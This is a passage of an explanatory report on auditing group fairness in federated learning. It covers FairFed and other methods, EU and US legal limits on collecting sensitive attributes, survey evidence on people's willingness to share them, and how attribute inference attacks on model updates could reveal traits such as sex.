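Clients with very few members of one group are only slightly better off. At a bank with ten women, one decision changes the women's approval rate by ten percentage points. Experiments often avoid this situation, but real federations cannot guarantee that they will. *FedFACT* (2025), which presents a method with separate controls for local and global fairness, limits how unevenly it divides its data so that every client has enough people from each group to assess local fairness.

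### Equal performance across clients

Equal accuracy at every client does not rule out a gap between groups or show how large the gap is. In the loan examples, each bank approves exactly half its applicants, both when the two banks approve only men and when they favour opposite sexes. If all 200 applicants would have repaid, the model's accuracy is 50% at each bank in both cases, but the global gap is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

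Rychener and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment. They trained models to predict which US communities have more violent crime than the national average, with states as clients and communities grouped by their share of Black residents. One of the methods they compared, which trains for the worst-off client, did not produce group fairness.

Equal performance across clients is also a questionable goal. Some clients have data that are harder to predict, so forcing equal loss can mean making the model worse for the others. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) instead compares each client's loss with the best loss achievable on that client's data. This removes the incentive to make the model worse for some clients just to equalize loss, but it still compares clients rather than the people whose data they hold.

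In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers and found that performance fairness was most often defined as similar performance across clients. They object that researchers often don't say whether they mean to protect institutions or individuals. When the clients are hospitals, the model's errors affect patients, but comparing performance across hospitals does not show which patients are affected.

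### How FairFed measures the global gap

Clients can help to calculate the global gap without publishing their own. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, designed a training method that does this in every round and then uses the result to adjust the clients' weights. For equal opportunity it works as follows:

1. Before training, each client counts the women and the men in its data who repaid. Secure aggregation gives the server the two totals, and the server sends them to the clients.
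2. In each round, every client tests the current global model on its own records. It divides the number of approved women who repaid by the federation's total of women who repaid, does the same for men, and subtracts the men's figure from the women's.
3. Secure aggregation adds up these differences. The sum is the global gap, which the server sends back along with the global accuracy.
4. Each client calculates the distance Δₖ between its local gap and the global gap. Secure aggregation supplies the average distance Δ̄.
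5. Each client changes its weight from ωₖ to ωₖ − β(Δₖ − Δ̄), where β sets the strength of the adjustment. It multiplies its parameters by the new weight and sends them through secure aggregation, and the server divides the total by the sum of the weights.

The first three steps amount to an audit. In the earlier example of 1,000 past loans, the model approved 150 of the 200 women who repaid and 360 of the 450 men who repaid. Suppose these borrowers came from two banks. Bank 1 has 100 of the women and 300 of the men, and the model approves 90% of each group. Bank 2 has the other 100 women and 150 men, and the model approves 60% of each group. The gap within each bank is therefore zero. Each bank divides its approvals by the totals for both banks, so Bank 1 submits 90/200 − 270/450 = −0.15 and Bank 2 submits 60/200 − 90/450 = 0.10. The sum is −0.05, which is the correct overall gap of 5 percentage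 points against women.

The weight adjustment favours clients whose local gap is close to the global one, rather than clients with small gaps. Each client is also supposed to reduce bias in its own training, for example by reweighting its records. Ezzeldin and colleagues reason that this will help the federation most at clients whose bias resembles the overall bias. With the two banks, both local gaps differ from the global gap by 0.05, so neither difference is above average and the weights don't change. FairFed would measure the global gap correctly, but its weight adjustment would not reduce it.

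If a client has only one group, FairFed sets its weight using the distance between the client's accuracy and the global accuracy, instead of the distance between the local and global fairness gaps. In a test on the Adult dataset with two all-female and three all-male clients, this reduced the equal opportunity gap by 27% compared with ordinary federated averaging. Local reweighting had almost no effect there, since no client had two groups to balance. FairFed needs the accuracy substitute only to set weights. It can still compute the global gap directly, because an all-female client can submit its figure for women.

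The main experiments used Adult, with sex as the attribute, and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend, with race. The table gives equal opportunity gaps when the groups were divided very unevenly or almost evenly among the clients. Values near zero are fairer:

| Method | Adult, uneven | Adult, even | COMPAS, uneven | COMPAS, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.174 | −0.180 | −0.065 | −0.078 |
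| Best local correction alone | 0.052 | 0.014 | −0.055 | −0.035 |
| FairFed with reweighting | −0.017 | 0.013 | −0.057 | −0.061 |
| FairFed with FairBatch, another local correction | −0.020 | −0.004 | −0.048 | −0.031 |

FairFed has a clear advantage on the Adult dataset when data is split unevenly across clients, though its accuracy is about half a percentage point lower. On COMPAS, the advantage is slight or absent. These figures are also favourable because Ezzeldin and colleagues chose the training settings that brought each method's gap closest to zero.

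Two tests used naturally divided data. With US states as clients and race as the attribute, local reweighting slightly widened the gap in income predictions, from −0.062 to −0.066, while FairFed narrowed it to −0.050. With three groups of nurses at a Los Angeles hospital as clients, FairFed cut the gap between women and men in stress predictions from −0.199 to 0.004. That model was right only 56% of the time, so the small gap is a weak reason to prefer it.

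FairFed also depends on the clients' cooperation. On the Adult dataset, it beat local reweighting without the weight adjustment only when at least 40% of clients corrected their own training. Rychener and colleagues found that FairFed did well on real data but lost accuracy, much as purely local methods did, on artificial data in which the groups' positions were reversed from one client to the next. In the artificial data, a perfectly accurate model was fair globally but unfair at every client, so local corrections moved the model away from the best solution.

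The method has more basic limits as an audit, because it requires every client to know the sex of the people in its data and the server to trust the figures it receives. Secure aggregation hides each client's figures, so the server cannot tell whether they are true.

### Clients with different biases

In the loan examples, both banks are biased on the same attribute. In *FeDa4Fair*, Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) built test datasets for federations whose clients have different biases. In what they call attribute bias, some clients are most unfair by sex and others by race. In value bias, all clients are unfair by race, but different racial groups fare worst at different clients. The researchers warn that a server that checks one overall metric can get an "illusion of fairness".

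Their main test for attribute bias used income data from 50 US states and Puerto Rico. They dropped records selectively until every client had a demographic parity gap above 0.09. The gap was larger by sex at 22 clients and by race at 29. They then compared models that clients trained alone with three federated models. Ordinary federated averaging increased both gaps at most clients. Two fairness methods set to reduce the gap by sex did so at every client. But at nearly every client they also produced a larger gap by race than the local models had, which an audit by sex alone would have missed. That gap was still smaller than under ordinary averaging.

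To study value bias, Heilmann and colleagues used five racial categories. After federated training, more clients had their largest gap for the small "Others" category, and the fairness methods strengthened this pattern. Some of this may be chance, because a tiny group's rate is unreliable and will often produce the largest gap. When they divided Wyoming into five parts, two had a racial gap of 1.00, the maximum possible, in the recorded incomes alone. The gaps are also partly artificial, because the researchers enlarged them on purpose. Taik and colleagues found only one group fairness paper that both described a real federated application and tested its method on data from one, so there is little real-world evidence to compare with these simulations.

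In self-audits, clients must therefore all report on the same attributes and groups. If each bank reports only its largest gap, one figure may compare women with men and another Asian applicants with everyone else, and no calculation can combine them.

Opposite biases can also be useful in training. *FADE* (Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2025) shows that unfair updates can cancel each other out when the server combines them, which leaves a fairer global model. That model may be fairer for people at both clients, whereas if only the local gaps cancel in an audit's total, people at both clients still face a biased model.

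### Which gap matters when each client uses the model

Rychener and colleagues suggest choosing the fairness criterion by application. Employers that share a model for ranking job applicants may each need to avoid racial discrimination in their own hiring, so the local gap matters. Banks that share a credit model may want to avoid disadvantaging women across the whole population, so the global gap matters. For an app that rates photos, similar results on every phone may be enough.

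A woman whom Bank 1 rejects because of her sex does not benefit from Bank 2 favouring women unless she can easily apply there instead. Where people deal with one institution at a time, a global gap of zero does little to excuse a large local gap, so an auditor of a bank or hospital should start with the local gap. Many banks and hospitals also adapt a shared model to their own data, and the audit then has to cover the adapted version.

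The global gap can show that women mostly apply to banks where the model approves few people, which no single client can determine alone. This can happen even when every bank treats its own applicants evenly. The cause may be a real difference in incomes or a model that gives too much weight to a feature such as postcode. The gap does not distinguish between these causes, but a regulator responsible for the whole market would have reason to investigate.

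Some methods target both local and global disparity. *LoGoFair* (2025), for example, adjusts a finished model's decisions under both constraints. Meeting both can limit accuracy, though. Hamman and Dutta calculated that on artificial data where one client was 90% women and the other 90% men, no model with zero local and zero global disparity could be more than 64% accurate.

If every client provides its counts by group, decision and outcome, an auditor can calculate each local gap and add the counts to get the global one. Clients may refuse, because detailed local figures can expose individuals. Cryptographic methods can sum the counts privately, but an auditor who receives only the totals will miss local gaps that cancel out across clients. To reveal these, each client could submit a 1 if its local gap exceeds an agreed limit and a 0 if it does not, so that the total shows how many clients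 fail. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Corbucci, 2026) uses a similar idea to select models, requiring a set proportion of clients to satisfy a criterion. A client with only one group, such as a phone with a single user, would have no local gap to check, so in a federation of phones an auditor can measure only the global gap.

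## When the sensitive attribute was never collected

A client can count approvals by group only if someone has recorded each applicant's group. FairFed assumes that every client has this record, but in many federations some don't. People call an attribute "missing" in three different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

### Private, unrecorded and undefined attributes

Sometimes the client has the attribute on file but is not allowed to share it. A hospital that records ethnicity can fill in its own part of the audit table, so the only difficulty is adding up the hospitals' tables without exposing anyone. The hospitals can do this with secure multiparty computation, a kind of cryptography in which several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and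 colleagues, 2026) describes how the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure wage gaps by gender and race.

In other cases, people know their sensitive attribute but nobody has recorded it. This is usual on phones, since a keyboard app has no reason to ask for its user's ethnicity. Cryptography alone does not help, because there are no recorded values to encrypt and add up. Someone has to ask people for the attribute or estimate it from other data, such as surnames and addresses. If the company asks, the phone can store the answer and share it only as part of an encrypted total.

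Auditing is harder when nobody has defined the relevant group. A keyboard may work badly for people who mix two languages in one sentence, but an auditor can't ask users whether they belong to that group until someone has thought of it. One option is to find such groups first, for example by studying complaints. Taik and colleagues mention location and language preference as groupings that can come from general knowledge of the system. Another option is to limit the model's loss for every group above a certain size. This requires no group labels, but it doesn't identify the people the model serves badly.

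One federation can contain all of these situations because, as Taik and colleagues note, clients work under different legal and institutional conditions that affect what they can collect or share. If only half the banks have recorded ethnicity, an audit of those banks describes only their applicants.

### Ethnicity and sex under the GDPR

EU privacy law allows fairness audits by sex and age, and restricts them for ethnicity without banning them outright, though it is often given as the reason these attributes are missing. For US lenders, the main obstacle to collecting sensitive attributes is an anti-discrimination rule.

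Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views or trade union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank that wants to compare women with men needs only an ordinary legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that the customers' interests don't override.

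An audit by ethnicity does need an exception. Even asking people their ethnicity counts as "processing", because the term includes collecting data. One exception is explicit consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw at any time. He and colleagues cite arguments that job applicants may be unable to consent freely, because the employer has so much power over them. Someone who urgently needs a loan may be in a similar position. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it.

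The GDPR's principle of data minimisation also applies to every attribute, including sex. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. A keyboard maker doesn't need anyone's ethnicity to suggest the next word, so it should not collect ethnicity for that purpose. If the purpose is an audit by ethnicity, the attribute is clearly relevant, and the principle limits what else the company may collect. Measuring equal opportunity, for example, requires each person's group, decision and outcome, but not their name or date of birth.

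An organisation that already holds the data must also check whether it may use them for a new purpose. The GDPR treats statistical purposes as compatible with the original one if there are suitable safeguards. An audit that produces only totals probably counts as statistical, but a hospital would still need an Article 9 exception to audit by ethnicity.

### The AI Act's permission for bias detection

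The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides the legal basis that bias detection needs under the public-interest exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened this permission. The old Article 10(5) covered only "providers" of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them. The new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, also covers "deployers" of high-risk systems, the organisations that use them, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

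This change helps federations because the clients usually hold the records needed for an audit. A bank that uses a shared model built by someone else would generally be a deployer, so the old article gave it no permission to use its customers' ethnicity to look for bias.

The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed a weaker test of simple necessity, but legislators restored the stricter wording, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January, according to the National Law Review (2026). Article 4a then sets six conditions:

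- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- The data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
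- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The first condition is easier to meet in a federation than it may look, because a group gap cannot be calculated from model parameters alone and an unrepresentative test set can miss one. The ban on transmission has more practical effect, because it prevents clients that rely on this permission from contributing records that include ethnicity to a test set on the server. The deletion rule can make repeated audits awkward, since a bank that corrects a bias this year may have to ask its customers for their ethnicity again next year.

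For organisations other than providers of high-risk systems, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union's legislators give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. A hospital's diagnostic model would probably meet this condition too, but a keyboard that suggests slightly worse words to one ethnic group might not. For these organisations, the permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, and may use the permission now to prepare.

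### What the EU rules leave open

Article 4a does not mention encrypted computation. A bank that counts its own customers by ethnicity and reports only through secure aggregation seems fairly safe legally, because no customer's ethnicity leaves the bank. The legal position is less clear for the hiring protocol that He and colleagues describe, in which a trusted third party splits each applicant's attribute into two masked parts, keeps one and gives the other to the hiring company. Neither part alone reveals the attribute, but the third party handles the attribute while splitting it. Applicants can consent to this, but a company that relied on Article 4a instead would have to argue that the arrangement does not give another party access to it.

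The GDPR applies only to information about "an identified or identifiable natural person", so it does not cover every total. An approval rate for thousands of women is generally not personal data, but a count of one rejected woman at a small branch may be.

The same question arises for the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. National data protection authorities have to assess this case by case. If a federation's global model fails the test, data protection law applies to exchanging it within the federation, even though nobody could calculate a group fairness gap from it.

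The rules also don't specify which ethnic groups an audit should compare, or whether it should measure demographic parity or equal opportunity. More changes may follow, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

### US lenders: forbidden to ask, or required to

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Not knowing an applicant's race makes it harder for a lender to discriminate on purpose, but also harder to notice that its model disadvantages one group.

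An exception applies to a "self-test", in which a lender checks its own compliance. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that federal law forbids discrimination based on their answer or their refusal to give one. If it plans to infer some missing answers from an applicant's appearance or surname, it must tell them that too.

For home loans, the rule is nearly the reverse. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age when someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home. Many mortgage lenders must also report race, ethnicity and sex under a separate regulation. A US bank may therefore have a record of race for its mortgage applicants but not its credit card applicants.

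| Attribute | EU, any sector | US credit in general | US loans to buy or refinance a main home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Special category, needs an exception | Lender may not ask, except in a self-test | Lender must ask |
| Religion | Special category, needs an exception | Lender may not ask, except in a self-test | Not a required question, so the general ban applies |
| Sex | Ordinary personal data | Lender may not ask, except in a self-test | Lender must ask |
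| Age | Ordinary personal data | No ban on asking in § 1002.5 | Lender must ask |

A European bank that has its customers' sex on file may be able to audit its car loans straight away, whereas an American bank would first have to set up a self-test. The US rules apply to lenders, not to hospitals or keyboard makers.

A rule published in April 2026 and effective from 21 July affects audits of US lending. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral policy that puts one group at a disadvantage. The CFPB's summary mentions no change to the ban on asking about sensitive attributes or to the mortgage questions, so lenders can collect the same data as before but have less legal reason to analyse them. Greenberg Traurig's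 *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading. Consumer advocates strongly oppose the rule, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that it severely weakens the agency's fair lending enforcement.

In May, the CFPB (2026) narrowed the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans and gave them until 1 January 2028 to comply. The rule drops the reasons for denial, which could help explain a gap between groups, and the finer subcategories of race and ethnicity. If a form records business owners only as "Asian", an auditor cannot find a problem that affects Vietnamese owners but not Indian ones.

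### Would people share the attribute?

Even where the law allows asking about a sensitive attribute, people can decline to answer. In a study by He and colleagues, job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR were surveyed about sharing sensitive data to monitor automated hiring systems for bias. The researchers recruited 833 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed 795 responses. They recruited 300 extra non-white participants so that about 40% of the final sample was non-white. The sample was also highly educated, with 74% having attended university.

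The survey first explained secure multiparty computation with pictures, and participants had to pass a short comprehension test. Five times, each person then chose between two invented monitoring schemes or rejected both. The schemes differed in seven features, including the payment, the organisation storing the data and the type of privacy protection. Afterwards, participants ranked the features by importance and rated each option separately.

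Participants ranked privacy protection first and payment last, but when they chose between complete schemes, payment carried the most weight (23.6% of the total), followed by who stores the data (20.3%), the fairness goal (19.2%) and the type of privacy protection (15.1%).

However, these weights depend on the options offered. Payment ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card, while every scheme at least anonymised and encrypted the data, so the lower weight on privacy protection doesn't show that people would accept a scheme without any. People who take surveys for money may also care more about payment than most job seekers do.

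The ratings run from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), so 50 is neutral. They are average scores, not percentages of people who would agree:

| Feature | Option | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | 40.3 |
| | $5 gift card | 79.9 |
| Privacy protection | Anonymised and encrypted | 76.2 |
| | The same, with storage split between parties | 86.5 |
| Where the data are stored | Research centre | 76.9 |
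| | Specialised company | 56.7 |
| Who monitors | Auditor or regulator | 73.6 |
| | Developer of the hiring system | 63.5 |
| Data collected | Demographics only | 66.7 |
| | Demographics and hiring decisions | 70.2 |
| | The same, plus qualifications | 75.3 |

Sharing data for free was the only option to score below neutral, which is discouraging for an auditor with no budget. But participants preferred schemes that collect more data, and He et al. suggest this is because people felt the extra data would do more for fairness. An auditor needs hiring decisions to measure demographic parity and qualifications to measure metrics such as equal opportunity, and asking for these did not deter participants.

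Some groups were more willing to share than others. Non-white participants rated basic anonymisation and encryption at 80.2, compared with 73.6 among white participants. People aged 45 or over were more accepting of unpaid sharing than younger people (46.4 versus 39.0), and men responded slightly more to a $5 payment than everyone else.

These results all concern hypothetical schemes, and people may act differently when a real company asks for their ethnicity. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Berke and colleagues with US Amazon users, in which money mattered more in practice than in hypothetical questions. They also cite Silber and colleagues, who found overall sharing rates of only 24% for Twitter data and 6.1% for data from health apps. Neither study covered fairness audits, but both give reason to doubt that a rating of 75 means most people would take part.

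### When people refuse to answer

Suppose a model approves 190 of 400 women and 390 of 600 men, as in the earlier lending example, but the lender has not recorded anyone's sex. The lender now asks the applicants for this information.

A low response rate does not in itself distort the result. If 30% of women and 90% of men respond, regardless of whether their loans were approved, the lender counts 57 approvals among 120 women and 351 among 540 men. The approval rates are still 47.5% and 65%, although the figure for women is less precise.

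The result does go wrong if the decision affects who replies. For example, if 190 of 400 women were approved, and 80% of the approved women reply but only 40% of the rejected women do, then 152 of the 236 women who reply were approved. This raises the women's measured approval rate from 47.5% to 64.4%. If the decision doesn't affect whether men reply, their measured rate stays at 65%, and the measured gap shrinks from 17.5 percentage points to 0.6.

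So the timing of the question matters. In He and colleagues' protocol, applicants share their data after the hiring process, when they may already know whether they got the job. US mortgage lenders ask during the application, so the decision can't influence the answer. But applicants who expect a rejection may still be more reluctant to answer, or may fear that the lender will use the answer against them.

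An auditor can calculate how far refusals to answer could put the measured gap from the true one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants refuse, 50 of them approved and 50 rejected. Among those who answer, the model approves 170 of 360 women and 360 of 540 men, a gap of 19.4 percentage points. If all the approved refusers were men and all the rejected ones women, the true gap would be 28.0 points. In the opposite case, it would be 7.4 points. A refusal rate of only 10% leaves the true gap uncertain across a range of about 20 points, although these extremes are unlikely.

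Different response rates across clients can also distort the total, even when refusal within each client is unrelated to the sensitive attribute or the decision. In the earlier example, Bank 1 rejects all of its 90 women and 10 men, and Bank 2 approves all of its 10 women and 90 men, so the true gap is 80 points. If everyone at Bank 2 answers but only a tenth of each group at Bank 1 does, the pooled answers show 10 of 19 women and 90 of 91 men approved, a gap of 46 points.

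Each bank can fix this error by dividing its counts by its response rate before submitting them. Bank 1 would then report 90 rejected women instead of 9, and the total would be correct. A phone with one owner can't make this correction, because its response rate is either zero or 100%.

When a US mortgage applicant declines to give their ethnicity, race or sex, the CFPB requires the lender to record them from appearance or surname as far as possible. In online applications without video, the lender has only the surname. This practice fills in some missing data but introduces errors, and the lender making the guesses is the one under scrutiny.

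### When people give false answers

False answers usually make a gap look smaller. If 10% of the women in the lending example say they are men and 10% of the men say they are women, whatever the decision, the lender records 210 approvals among 420 "women" and 370 among 580 "men". The rates are 50% and 63.8%, so the gap falls from 17.5 points to 13.8. In general,

measured gap = (c₀ + c₁ − 1) × true gap

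where c₀ is the share of recorded women who really are women and c₁ is the share of recorded men who really are men. Here they are 360/420 and 540/580, which gives a factor of 0.79. The formula also applies to a lender's mistaken guesses, provided that the mistakes do not depend on the decision.

If false answers depend on the model's decision, the measured gap can grow. Suppose everyone answers truthfully except for 40 rejected men who say they are women. The approval rates become 190 of 440 for women and 390 of 560 for men, and the measured gap is 26.5 points. People might misreport by accident, or because they want the model to fail its audit.

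An auditor who knew c₀ and c₁ could divide by the factor and recover the true gap. Estimating them requires comparing a sample of answers with a reliable record, such as an official register. Secure computation makes this harder because it hides individual answers from everyone, including the auditor.

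## What updates and fairness reports reveal about sensitive attributes

A server that can't ask people for their sex can sometimes infer it from the updates it receives. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) report that an existing attack correctly guessed the sex in clients' training records 71% of the time. But updates do not determine whether a model treats women and men equally, so they seem inadequate for an audit even though they can compromise privacy.

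Both can be true because an attacker and an auditor start with different knowledge and need different results. The attacker typically knows everything about a person except their sex, and uses the update to infer it. Guessing correctly seven times in ten is already a privacy problem. An auditor who has only the updates lacks the other facts as well, and needs approval rates accurate to within a few percentage points.

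Attribute inference attacks work when the sensitive attribute, such as sex, is one of the model's inputs, or when the attacker has outside data on how the attribute relates to the inputs.

### Filling in one missing value

*Robust Privacy* (2026) traces attribute inference to a study of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An adversary who knew a patient's recommended dose and background could infer the patient's genetic markers. Like that study, later ones typically assume that the adversary knows every attribute but one.

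In a federation, the attacker is usually the server. It has the model, the training procedure, the parameters it sent to a client and the parameters the client returned. If it also has each record's other features and outcome, it can simulate the client's training with different candidate values for sex and compare each resulting update with the real one. It then guesses the values whose update matches most closely.

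Suppose a bank trains a logistic regression on three customers whose sex is private. The model's weight on sex is still zero, so its predictions don't depend on it. The prediction errors, pᵢ − yᵢ, are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2. The gradient for the sex column is the sum of the men's errors divided by three. If the bank sends a gradient of −0.1, the men's errors must add up to −0.3. Only one of the eight ways to label the customers gives that total, with the first two as men and the third as a woman.

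With 20 customers, more than a million labellings are possible, and many give almost the same total. The model's other parameters provide further clues, but a client usually takes many training steps and sends only the overall change. Each record's contribution gets harder to pick out as the client's dataset grows.

Lyu and Chen (2021), in *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, adapted this attack to updates that clients send after a full pass over their data. It adjusts its guesses step by step to make the calculated update match the real one, instead of trying every labelling. They tested it on shopping records with 600 yes-or-no attributes, hiding whether each customer had bought a particular product. The attack was right for every record when the client held 50 of them, and for 83% when it held 1,000. On genetic data with four possible values, accuracy fell from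 44% to 27.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

Even the 83% overstates how much the update revealed, because a classifier that Lyu and Chen trained on 1,000 public records, without using the update, guessed the same purchases correctly 82% of the time. Some attribute inference is therefore little more than imputation, the routine practice of filling in missing values from known ones.

### Inferring sex from income predictions

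The 71% result comes from four clients that trained a small neural network on US census data, with sex among the features. The network predicted whether a person earned more than the median of $39,000. When the network instead predicted the income itself, gradient matching did worse, with an accuracy of 60% when each client had 64 records and 50%, no better than chance, when each had 256.

Predicting a number instead of a category does not protect privacy, though. Diana and colleagues turned to an attack that uses the client's model instead of its gradient. For each record, the attacker enters both possible values for sex and picks the one whose prediction is closer to the person's known income. If the model predicts $48,000 for a man and $41,000 for an otherwise identical woman, and the person earns $47,000, the attacker guesses that the person is a man.

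For linear regression trained by least squares, Diana and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy:

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E/θ²

Here E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data, and θ is the coefficient of the sensitive attribute. With sex coded as 0 or 1, switching it changes the prediction by θ. The attack can pick the wrong value for a person only if the model's error for that person is at least θ/2, or a squared error of at least θ²/4. Since the squared errors average E, at most a fraction 4E/θ² of the records can have errors that large.

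If θ is $10,000 and the typical error (the square root of E) is $2,000, the attack is right for at least 84% of records. If the typical error is $5,000, the bound is zero. Income predictions are often off by more than half of what sex contributes, so the bound will seldom guarantee much for them, although the attack may still do better than the bound. Because a smaller error raises the bound, the attacker tries to get a model that fits the client's own data as closely as possible.

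A passive server, which follows the protocol, can use the last model the client returned. An active server can go further by sending the client a modified copy of the client's own model in place of the average. Repeating this makes the model fit that client's records more and more closely. The table gives the share of correct guesses for neural networks that predict income or medical charges:

| Data | Hidden attribute | Gradient matching, passive | Model-based, passive | Model-based, 50 active rounds |
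|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, Louisiana, 10 clients | Sex | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| Income, 50 states and Puerto Rico, 51 clients | Sex | 55% | 56% | 78% |
| Medical charges, 2 clients | Smoking | 87% | 96% | 97% |

The Louisiana figures depend on an artificial division of the data. High-earning men and low-earning women made up 90% of the records at half the clients, and low-earning men and high-earning women made up 90% at the other half. Anyone who knew a client's pattern could therefore have guessed sex from income with 90% accuracy. When Diana and colleagues divided the records evenly, the passive model-based attack did slightly worse than gradient matching.

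The test with one client per state is more realistic. A server that followed the protocol did little better than chance in that test, while one that broke it reached 78%. Clients with few records were the most exposed, because a model overfits a small dataset more easily.

Smoking was easier to infer, presumably because it affects medical charges much more than sex affects income. Even when the clients added noise during training (ε = 1), the passive attack guessed smoking status correctly for 94% of the records at the one client tested.

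### Models with no column for the attribute

Updates from speech models can reveal a speaker's gender even when the models have no input labelled "gender". Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, trained models to recognise emotions in recordings of actors. Their attacker had no access to the clients' recordings. It trained similar models on public recordings of speakers whose gender it knew, then used the resulting updates to train a classifier to tell women's updates from men's. The classifier was correct about 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset and the speech features. A follow-up by Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that noise protected a single update much better than a series of updates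 from the same client.

Relabelling the speakers would not change their updates, as with the 200 loan applicants. The attacker learns the link between voice and gender from public recordings.

Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, attacked three speech recognition models using the update from a single utterance by each speaker. The attack distinguished native from non-native English speakers with 80% to 100% accuracy, and 18-to-24-year-olds from 35-to-44-year-olds with 94% to 100% accuracy. For gender, its accuracy was only 46% to 64%, although gender is easy to hear in a recording.

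Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned from many women and men, so neither required much adjustment, whereas an unfamiliar accent caused larger and more distinctive changes. To check this, they trained one of the models further on 137 recordings covering ten accents. The attack had identified each of these accents at least 90% of the time, but after the extra training it identified none of them more than 20% of the time. Five accents not in the extra recordings remained easy to identify. The samples are small (the gender test used 50 speakers, all reading the same text), but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

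### Could an auditor use these attacks?

An auditor needs only group rates, so some wrong labels are tolerable. If the guesses were equally unreliable whatever the model decided, the auditor could correct for the errors, as survey researchers do for false answers. With equal numbers of women and men and 71% accuracy for both, the measured gap would be 42% of the true gap, so the auditor would divide it by 0.42. At 56% accuracy, the auditor would divide by 0.12, which would also multiply any sampling error by about eight.

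Updates can also reveal aggregate information about a client's data. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection at oilfield sites, an aggregator that saw plain updates estimated each site's mix of attack types. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. But the model was being trained to predict those attack types, and models are usually not trained to predict sex, so the result may not carry over to it. Even an auditor who knew the share of women at each bank would not know how many of them the model approved.

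The larger problem is that the attack's errors depend on outcomes and decisions. In preliminary experiments with classification, Diana and colleagues found that the model-based attack inferred sex from the income label alone, predicting "man" for everyone with a high income and "woman" for everyone else.

Suppose an auditor of the 1,000 past loans used an attack that guessed "man" for everyone who repaid and "woman" for everyone who defaulted. The guess would be right for 650 of the 1,000 borrowers. The model approved 510 of the 650 who repaid and 70 of the 350 who defaulted, so the auditor would measure approval rates of 78.5% for "men" and 20% for "women". That is a gap of 58.5 percentage points, but the true gap is 17.5. The auditor could not calculate an equal opportunity gap, because no one who repaid would count as a woman. The audit would be measuring how well the model separates borrowers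 who repay from those who default, so a more accurate model would look less fair.

The accuracy of attribute inference also varies between groups. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), which studies such inference outside federated learning, finds that success depends heavily on how strongly the attribute correlates with the model's output, so accuracy can differ from one US state to another. In a federation, small clients would get more accurate labels than large ones.

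The speech results also suggest that an auditor could not rely on the attack to compare a model before and after it is improved for people with unfamiliar accents. The developer would make that improvement by training on more of those accents, and this same step stopped the attack from recognising them.

An active attack would produce more accurate labels, but the server would have to manipulate the training it is supposed to coordinate. The auditor would also need every person's other features and outcome, so most of the private data would already have left the clients. More accurate labels would expose the sex or ethnicity of more people, including those who had declined to give it.

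These attacks are more useful for auditing privacy. Diana and colleagues propose their attack as a way to measure leakage, and a federation could run the attack before launch on test records whose sensitive attributes it already knows.

### What fairness figures give away

A client's fairness report can expose a sensitive attribute more directly than its model updates do. If a phone with one owner reports an error rate under the heading "women", the heading alone reveals that the owner is a woman.

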